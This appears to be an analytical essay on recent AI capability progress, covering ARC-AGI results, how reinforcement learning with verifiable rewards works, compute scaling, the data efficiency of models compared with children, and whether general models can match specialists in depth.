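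ARC Prize attributes the progress mainly to computation at test time. It credits reasoning systems in 2024 and "refinement loops" in 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025). In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the demonstrations and revises it. This method suits ARC puzzles because a wrong rule usually fails on at least one demonstration, so the system can find its own mistakes. Similarly, ARC Prize observed that when Astra played the games, it wrote down the rules it had inferred in a compact shorthand of its own and used them to plan.

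Astra's scores on the Standard harness generally rose with reasoning effort, but the effort setting is a poor measure of total computation. The run with no reasoning effort cost almost $50,000, nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort, presumably because Astra made more moves when it reasoned less. That run still used substantial computation, so its 35.2% score doesn't show what Astra can do with almost none. The score also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because Astra had been trained further afterwards.

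The remaining explanation is training on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on most of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. A year later, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated digits into the right ARC colours in its reasoning, even though its prompt contained only grids of digits and didn't mention ARC. Its training data had evidently included a lot of ARC material.

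Claude Opus 5 was the first leading model finished after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic hasn't explained the model's jump to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and that practice on similar games is a plausible cause. The article compares this result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in an unusual way.

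Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a game with familiar mechanics doesn't test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning then agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3. Their points suggest that the model became better at unfamiliar games, but that ARC-AGI-3 overstated the improvement.

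### How RLVR works

Since practice may explain so much, it matters what practice does to a model. In a common form of RLVR, each round of training goes as follows:

1. A program gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as an equation to solve.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
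4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make every token in the above-average attempts slightly more likely, and every token in the below-average attempts slightly less likely.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. The checker doesn't assess the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. Over thousands of problems, though, habits such as checking a calculation or abandoning a failing approach lead to right answers more often than guessing does, so the model learns them.

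If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of one in a hundred, that happens in about 92% of groups of eight. With 64 attempts per problem, the model would succeed at least once nearly half the time, but the attempts would take eight times as much compute. Developers therefore look for problems the model can solve only some of the time. People suspect that RLVR can't create anything new because it rewards only what the model already produces sometimes.

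### Does practice create ability or bring it out?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded, a measure called pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find, while narrowing the range of solutions it tries.

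An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it no longer finds the rare approach that solves problem B.

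What this result shows about ability depends on whether one success in 256 attempts counts as being able to solve a problem. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the written solutions and found that some were sound, and their coding problems were much harder to pass by luck. But Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the original models reached many right answers through wrong reasoning. When they counted only attempts with both a right answer and sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the original ones.

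Other researchers objected that the training runs had been too short and too narrow. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed on every attempt. It improved most where the original was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original could already handle, the researchers saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had reported.

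This resolves much of the dispute. A short period of RLVR mostly selects among known methods in fields that pretraining covered well, such as school mathematics, but longer training can teach the model something new about kinds of puzzles that pretraining covered badly. An original model that fails several hundred attempts at a problem might still solve it eventually, but if that would take a million attempts, it means little to say that the model already had the ability.

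RLVR may mostly teach models to combine skills they already have in new ways. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no web page could describe them. A model first learned each function separately. After RLVR on problems that applied one function to the result of another, it could also handle longer chains than any it had practised. Training on written-out correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect. The experiment is artificial, but it addresses a weakness of the other studies, in which researchers can't check everything a model read in pretraining.

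Most human problem solving also combines known steps. If this counted only as crystallized ability, as a sceptic could argue, the definition of fluid ability would exclude nearly everything that people do on an ARC puzzle.

### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Training on problems with checkable answers focuses on mathematics and programming, where such problems are easiest to produce. If this training improves reasoning in general, it should also help in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

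Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics improved little in other fields. To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in two ways. The model often became worse at unrelated tasks when it learned by imitating written solutions, but its gains carried over much better when it learned by reinforcement. Imitation trains the model to reproduce someone else's wording at every token, while reinforcement favours solutions the model wrote itself, which disturbs its other abilities less.

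*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, covers six fields. Performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved with reinforcement learning in other fields. Logic puzzles, simulating a program's behaviour and reasoning about tables are rare in that text, and performance on them improved meaningfully only with reinforcement learning in the same field. The apparent transfer between fields may therefore partly be reinforcement learning making better use of what the model learned in pretraining, which helps least with problems that the text didn't cover.

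Both studies used fairly small models and short training runs by the standards of 2026, and developers now train models on many more kinds of task. More recently, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and that it improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. That would be striking transfer if true, but the model may still have been trained on other robot tasks, and no outside researcher has checked what it was trained on.

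### How much computation does practice take?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in October 2025 that raising a model's score from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) alone takes about 10,000 times as much RLVR compute. Giving a model more time to reason achieved the same gain with about 100 times as much reasoning compute.

He derived the numbers from OpenAI's published charts of o1 and o3 scores on the AIME. Each tenfold increase in reasoning at test time added about 30 points, so going from 20% to 80% takes two such increases. Each tenfold increase in RLVR added only about 15 points, so the same gain takes four. A longer series from o1 to o3 shows a similar rate for RLVR, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, or 15.5 points for each factor of ten.

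Developers could afford to scale RLVR despite such poor returns because they began with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RLVR from o1 to o3 might have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RLVR costs as much as pretraining, which was already true of Grok 4 judging by a chart from xAI, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord therefore expected perhaps one more cheap jump in reasoning and then slower progress.

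The estimate rests on one kind of competition problem and on charts from one company, OpenAI, which had removed the compute figures. Ord acknowledges that he couldn't check whether other companies' models behave the same way. The estimate also describes only one training method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare training recipes. They found that some choices changed how quickly a model approached its best score, while others changed the best score itself. A better recipe or a better set of problems could therefore yield the same gain with much less than 10,000 times the compute.

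The slowdown has not appeared in results since then. The best score on Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate through September 2026, and most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came after Ord wrote. Because developers rarely publish how much RLVR they use, outsiders can't tell whether they found better methods or just paid for more compute.

Ord also says that longer reasoning gives a model more time to solve a problem but doesn't make it more intelligent. That is true of a fixed model. But a model without RLVR usually can't do much with 30 times as many tokens, because it repeats itself or keeps following an early mistake. By Ord's own account, RLVR made the longer reasoning productive. A person who learned to think usefully about a problem for an hour instead of two minutes would have gained an ability, even if her two-minute answers were no better than before.

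### General ability or more trained skills?

On the more generous harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It learned the rules of hidden games by playing them, which looks very much like the adaptation that Chollet said in 2024 would change his mind. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and says it was wrong.

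It is harder to establish how new the games were. Chollet's definition requires equal preparation, but a model that has practised on thousands of generated games has had more preparation than a member of the public seeing one for the first time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks people may look back on Astra as the point when AGI arrived. ARC Prize doesn't go that far, because its games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most situations people deal with.

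The scores at each launch also suggest caution. Reasoning models had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1 when ARC-AGI-2 launched, but they scored only 3% on the new test. They were doing well on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and they scored 0.5% on that. The second drop was partly due to a harness that discarded the models' own reasoning, but this can't explain the first. Recent models from different developers can also score about the same on ARC-AGI-2 and very differently on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 and 3% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 84% and 72%. A difference in harness might account for some of that gap, but we would expect closer scores on ARC-AGI-3's games if both models had acquired the same general ability to solve new problems.

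Models seem to have gained fluid ability, meaning that they can work out rules nobody has shown them, but this ability seems strongest in the kinds of task their developers have chosen for practice. Chollet did not credit models with this much in 2024, and pretraining alone did not produce it, but it falls short of the human versatility that AGI implies. As developers train models on more kinds of task, truly unfamiliar ones become harder to find, and the distinction between practised and unfamiliar tasks may matter less for ordinary work. It would still matter for research, where the important problems are often of a kind that nobody could have put in a training set. The best single piece of evidence would be models' first-day scores on a test whose format no developer has seen.

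## Does it matter that models need far more data than people?

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, so by his definition, needing enormous amounts of data counts against models.

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that language models learn very inefficiently, and that it isn't clear their training has become more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more, better and more varied data. He includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in this, because he sees it as a way to produce more good data.

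Some of Patel's evidence is indirect. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He suggests that they catch up quickly because a rival can train on a model's answers but can't copy its training methods in the same way. That is plausible, but methods also spread when engineers change employers and publish papers.

Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. That rate may be too high for young children. It comes to nearly a million words a month, which is near the top of the range of 100,000 to a million that Frank (2026) gives in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, lists model training sets of up to 40 trillion tokens, the figure for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

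| Learner | Words of language |
|---|---|
| Child, by age three | at most 30 to 40 million |
| Young adult, on Patel's estimate | 200 million |
| Chinchilla | about 1 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 30 trillion |

Llama 4 Scout's training set is about 150,000 times as large as the young adult's. Patel says the gap is nearly a million-fold, which would require a training set of more than 200 trillion tokens.

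### Would a big enough model close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each token. The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, while guesses for the largest models are around 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, but if it is, people might learn from less data simply because their brains are bigger.

Patel replies with the scaling law, in which the error from limited parameters, A/N^α, and the error from limited text, B/D^β, simply add up. Suppose a developer has split a fixed compute budget in the best possible way. Using 1% more parameters would lower the parameter term by about α per cent, and the matching 1% cut in text would raise the data term by about β per cent. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

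α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to (1 + β/α) times its old size without raising the loss. The amount of text can then fall by this factor:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5.

| Source of the constants | α | β | Reduction in text |
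|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Epoch AI's new fit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |

Patel's figure, about 10, slightly overstates the advantage of larger models. The new constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling*, which found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) adds that the standard procedure starts from heuristic values, so the constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise values. Moving Epoch's β by two standard errors in either direction gives a factor between 6.7 and 7.6. For unlimited parameters to save a factor of 1,000, both exponents would have to be about 0.1.

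By Epoch's constants, a model of unlimited size could match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion training tokens instead of the 1.4 trillion Chinchilla used. The young adult in Patel's comparison has taken in about 270 million tokens, so the model would still need about 700 times as many.

The calculation assumes that the developer started from the best split between parameters and data. Adding parameters would save more data for the small, cheap-to-run models that many developers now train on extra text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the same formula cuts the data needed by a factor of about 170, to 90 billion tokens. Developers' commercial choices therefore explain part of the gap between models and people, but most of it remains.

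The formula also assumes that the training method stays the same and that no text is repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs on 5 to 500 billion tokens, so it may not hold for a model with unlimited parameters or for one trained on the amount of language a person hears.

The argument's biggest weakness is that it uses loss to measure skill. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. A person who has read 200 million words can reason well without matching Chinchilla's loss. The formula estimates how much text one model needs to predict as well as another, not how much it needs to think as well as a person. Patel may be right that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether," but the formula alone can't establish it.

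### Using more compute on less text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested what a developer can do with plenty of compute but little text. They used 200 million tokens of web text, close to the amount of language Patel estimates for a person.

The standard method failed when the researchers repeated the text too often or made the model too large, because the model then fitted the training text too closely and became worse at predicting new text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorization by pulling parameters towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training a single very large model, perhaps because each had learned different patterns.

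Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method, even with unlimited compute, would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these techniques. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain, from a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total. These gains are large for such simple changes, and they show that developers had not been trying hard to use less text. Even if a fivefold gain could be multiplied by the saving from unlimited parameters, the total would be only about fortyfold.

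Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) suggests a more radical approach, which is to train enormous models on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with unusually large adjustments to the parameters at each step. Such a model would memorize little and perform badly for most of its training, then suddenly start to generalize as people do. Gwern thinks the brain may work this way, but rates the idea "unlikely".

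Catapulting is still a conjecture, though the results from Kim and colleagues offer it slight support. With strong weight decay, the exponent on parameters rose from Chinchilla's 0.34 to about 1, so the benefit of size depends on how developers train. But their largest single model had 1.4 billion parameters, and Gwern's test would need several trillion. Little evidence yet suggests that variety alone helps much, either. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of text, mixing speech from more children's homes clearly improves prediction of other speech but has less effect on grammar.

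### What people already know

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which appeared before Patel's essay, argues that comparisons like his are unfair. A new network starts with random parameters, whereas a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a simple video game to remove clues that people normally use. For instance, they replaced recognizable objects with plain blocks and disguised which surfaces a player could stand on. With the main visual clues hidden, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, compared with less than two for the original. Much of their speed in the original game had come from what they already knew.

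Models also learn faster once they have a good starting point. A pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and Gwern cites an experiment in which models learned to translate an unknown language from a single grammar book. Patel objects that a trained model still needs huge amounts of extra data to add a skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. He gives no measurement, and the two sides are describing different kinds of learning. What a model picks up from reading a document lasts only for that session. Making a skill permanent normally requires changing the model's parameters, which takes many more examples.

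Children also see, hear and touch the world. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates the visual part as follows:

1. About a million fibres in each optic nerve carry roughly 10 bits a second each.
2. The second eye adds only about 20% more information, because both eyes see much the same scene.
3. Over about 200 million waking seconds by age 12, this comes to some 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
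4. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at 4 bits per token.

By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model. But most of it is repetitive, which is why Gwern dismisses the raw figure. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall for an hour learns almost nothing new. If Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all human experience is right, people get far less data than models.

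Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, offers a better test in the comments on the essay. People born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly involve sight, and so are deafblind people. Byrnes puts vision at more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he gives the figure from memory and says the method of counting is disputed. If people can lose nearly all that data and still become generally intelligent, the amount of data can't explain why people learn so efficiently.

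This evidence is persuasive about vision but less so about experience in general. Blind children still handle objects, move around and talk to people who respond to them. Many deafblind people could see or hear in early childhood, so they are a less clear test than people blind from birth.

Evolution might have given people another head start, in the form of a better learning method or drives such as curiosity that direct their attention to useful experience. It can't have given them anything like a pretrained model's store of knowledge, because the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes.

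Byrnes therefore thinks the method matters. Developers know of no general algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watch videos, read books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that the computer in a car may be too small for a model that could do this. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed parameters. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses.

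The essay also points to systems that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2 exceeded the average human score on a set of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play, although people beat it on 11 of them. Byrnes objects that imagined practice also takes time. A person replaying a chess game in her head isn't taking in much else, so a program that practises millions of imaginary games isn't learning as she does. This objection matters when comparing such programs with the brain, but it matters less to a developer with plenty of compute and little data.

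### Do children learn faster as they go?

Frank compared the course of learning as well as the total amount of data. He used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. His statistical model assumes that children accumulate experience as they hear language, and that they start to say a word when their experience reaches that word's threshold. An exponent, κ, describes how the contribution of new experience changes over time. If κ is 1, all experience counts equally, and the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age. If κ is higher, later experience counts for more.

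In five datasets on children, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, a 10% increase in age multiplies a child's odds of saying a word by about 2.7. For small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1, so these models, unlike the children, didn't get better at learning words.

The difference may come from brain development, or from children using the language they know to work out what new words mean. But Frank relied on what children say, and toddlers may understand a word long before they can say it, so some of the acceleration could be in speaking rather than learning. His models were also tiny, and a large model's ability to learn from its prompt might be closer to what children do.

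Some subjects also take more language to learn than others. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of recordings from 20 families. On a grammar test where guessing gives 50%, one model scored 55% when trained on an average family's 142,000 tokens and 67% when trained on all 2.8 million. Its score on basic knowledge of the world stayed at 50%. The long-tail argument would predict this difference. But the models had only the transcripts, while the children could see what their parents were talking about.

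Better-designed small models can do well with less training text than larger models used. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on a fixed, limited amount of text, the winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The contest tested grammar and other language tasks, not the breadth of knowledge people expect from a chatbot.

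### How much text is left?

If models can't learn much more efficiently, developers will eventually need more text than people have written. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply:

| Source of text | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| All pages in search engines' indexes | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
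| The whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much web text is too poor in quality to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates, and that training on it several times could be worth as much as having up to five times more text. Their central estimate of the effective supply was about 300 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

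In 2024 they forecast that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. That period has only just begun, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The largest training set on the LessWrong essay's list, at 40 trillion tokens, is well below the central estimate of the available text, but companies rarely publish the figures for their best closed models. In late 2023 the sceptic in the Dwarkesh Podcast debate wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out the next year. Training sets have continued to grow since then.

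According to Kim and colleagues, the amount of web text grows by about 3% each year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If developers use that compute to increase parameters and text in equal proportion, they need twice as much text each year. Starting from 40 trillion tokens, they would need 300 trillion in about three years.

Training on the same text repeatedly helps up to a point. Four passes can work almost as well as having four times as much text, and the best models in experiments by Kim and colleagues trained on their text 8 or 16 times. More passes eventually made the results worse. Repetition also can't supply facts or methods missing from the text.

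### Training on text that nobody wrote

Synthetic data, which a program or model generates, can also help models learn more from existing text. In a 2025 method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, researchers find pairs of documents on related subjects and train a model to write one from the other. The model then generates new documents for pretraining. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text.

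Before training a model on ordinary text, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns, each produced by a different hidden rule. To predict the next token, the model had to work out the rule from the preceding tokens. It later learned language about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as it did without this preparation. Preparing the model with the grid patterns also worked better than preparing it with ten times as many tokens of web text.

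The grids contained no facts about the world, so the model must have learned a more general skill from them, such as finding a rule and keeping track of it. That skill then helped it learn from text. This is good evidence that additional training data can add more than knowledge, although it doesn't show how much of this skill a model gains from the internet.

The compute to generate synthetic data costs money, and a model trained on its own mistakes may reinforce them.

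### Could a lack of data stop AI from speeding up?

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage: too few examples of a task (quantity), examples that are not good enough (quality), and no examples at all (coverage). Forethought thinks the first two are already reducing the gains from pretraining. Progress kept up in 2025 because reinforcement learning and other new methods made up for this.

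Forethought expects coverage to matter most in automating AI research. The internet has plenty of code, but few records of how a good researcher chooses what to try next. If practice on one kind of task doesn't help much with others, developers may have to produce data for each part of the work, which could cause a significant delay.

After that, Forethought imagines a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing many more chips. The systems would eventually run out of human examples better than their own work, and would have to produce better ones themselves. They would also have little training data about their own inventions, since nobody would have written tutorials on them. Forethought expects these problems to slow every step, but still expects each step to take less time than the one before.

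That conclusion depends on each step being slowed by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, making each one 50% longer gives 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. But if they take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, every step takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant proportional slowdown, but no measurements.

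Its answer for the rest of the economy is that AI systems doing AI research would invent a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, an AI system would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. This could solve the problem Patel describes, but only if data-hungry systems can invent that method first, and Patel leaves open whether they can.

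### Learning once and using it everywhere

Poor sample efficiency matters less commercially in a model than it would in a person. Someone who needed 100,000 lifetimes of reading to become a programmer could never finish, and even if they did, they could work on only one project at a time. A developer pays to train a model once and can then run many copies of it. If training cost a billion dollars and the copies handled ten billion sessions, it would add ten cents to the cost of each session.

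*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that models could remain 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate a great many jobs. This seems right for tasks that millions of people do in similar ways, because one expensive round of training serves all of them. The conclusion seems weaker for a procedure that only one company uses or a job that changes every few months. Patel thinks even software engineers often face problems far from anything in the training data, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

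By Chollet's measure, models fall furthest short of people when a lesson is too long for the prompt. A new employee can learn from a few hundred mistakes over a year and remember the lessons permanently, which models still can't do. A company can sometimes avoid the problem by collecting more examples, but not when a research question is truly new, because no examples exist yet.

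## Is knowing many fields the same as being expert in one?

A model can pass exams in law, medicine and chemistry without being able to do what a leading chemist does. Competence in many fields is breadth, and performance at the level of a field's best specialists is depth. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put the two on separate axes of a grid. A narrow system does one kind of task, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The levels compare performance with that of people:

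| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | An unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | The median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | The top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | The top 1% | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

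A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most tasks, so its overall level is a poor guide to how well it does in its best or worst field. A system could be competent overall and still prove theorems that no living mathematician can. The levels are also coarse at the top. If a field has 50,000 specialists, 500 are in the top 1%, but a handful may make most of the major discoveries.

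### Why people have to choose

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. If becoming an expert in a field takes 10,000 hours, she could master at most eight fields, and she would retire before using the last one. Most people therefore specialize and rely on others for the rest.

A developer can train one model on every field at once. As Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, no human lives long enough to train on as much material, or across as many fields, as models do. Rare facts take up parameters, so a model of a fixed size still has limited room for each field. That matters for a small model on a phone, but a company that can afford a larger model can add knowledge of chemistry without removing any knowledge of law.

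A model therefore doesn't have to give up depth to gain breadth, as a person does. But a model that has read everything in a field may still lack something the field's best specialists have.

### What specialists know that books leave out

*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late-2023 essay from Understanding AI, argues that AI will level off near human performance on many tasks because written knowledge goes no further than that. It gives the example of a physics student who might reach the limits of published physics after 20 textbooks, so that another 180 would mostly repeat what she knew.

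Some of what specialists know has never been written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built the laser, and even those people couldn't always say which details mattered.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most economically valuable tasks, such as raising money for a company, the internet has plenty of advice but hardly any records of the steps people took while doing them. Programming is an exception, because the published code is the work itself. Reed says Claude writes well about Dominion, a card game with a lot of strategy advice online, but isn't very good at playing it.

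Specialists also have to judge which problems are worth years of effort and what evidence would settle them. They learn this partly from failed projects. Even a good idea may need a lot of testing. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Reed adds that some feedback doesn't exist until a product is on sale, because customers haven't yet decided what they want.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Understanding AI that a more intelligent system might need less trial and error, because it could choose designs that work even if some measurements are slightly off. That seems right for engineering problems with many workable solutions. This approach is less helpful for studying how a particular disease works, because the researcher has to explain the disease as it is.

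### Buying expertise one skill at a time

AI companies pay specialists to supply some of what is missing from internet text. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes job listings from Mercor and Surge, two firms that recruit experts to produce training data. The firms want people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. The experts write sample answers and explain their reasoning and how to grade a model's attempts. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the industry already earns billions of dollars a year.

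Reed describes a similar business in practice environments, the software in which a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. At one supplier, Mechanize, an engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct one failure seen in a leading model. Reed takes this as evidence that models become good at what they practise rather than drawing on one growing general ability.

Companies hire people to demonstrate skills such as Word formatting, which suggests that general ability alone doesn't produce expertise, but this spending has other possible explanations. A company might buy the data because it is quicker than waiting for a more capable model, or because it needs experts to judge the model's work. It would also have reason to buy data for one skill if the training improved ten related skills. Experiments on reinforcement learning have found some transfer between fields,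 but companies rarely publish results that would show how much transfer the data they buy produces.

Even if companies have to buy expertise one field at a time, they can put all of it into the same model. The Understanding AI essay instead predicted many AIs with different strengths, with the best rocket-designing AI coming from rocket companies or their partners, because knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket.

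### General models that overtook specialized ones

In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg tried the specialized approach with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model. Just over half of its training text was financial. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published results with those of GPT-4, a general model, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 was much better at questions that required calculations from company reports, but BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organizations in financial documents.

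In medicine, a general model also outscored a specialized one on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had been adapted to medical questions, scored 86.5%. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 with no extra medical training, as they report in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). They showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason before replying, and took its most common answer over several attempts, with the options reordered each time.

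These comparisons show that a specialized model can quickly fall behind the next general one, which makes it a risky investment for a bank or hospital. They don't show that breadth caused the improvement, because GPT-4 was more capable than BloombergGPT to begin with, and a version of GPT-4 with extra financial training might have beaten both. The comparisons also covered only exam questions and short exercises, which are a small part of what a good doctor or analyst does.

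Specialized programs still lead in some fields. For example, no chatbot plays chess as well as Stockfish, but a general model that can run Stockfish doesn't need to play that well itself.

General models are also starting to do specialists' work. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked, although the success rate ranged from 90% on some targets to zero on others. Anthropic still expects expert protein designers to get better results by guiding the model.

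### Harder exams

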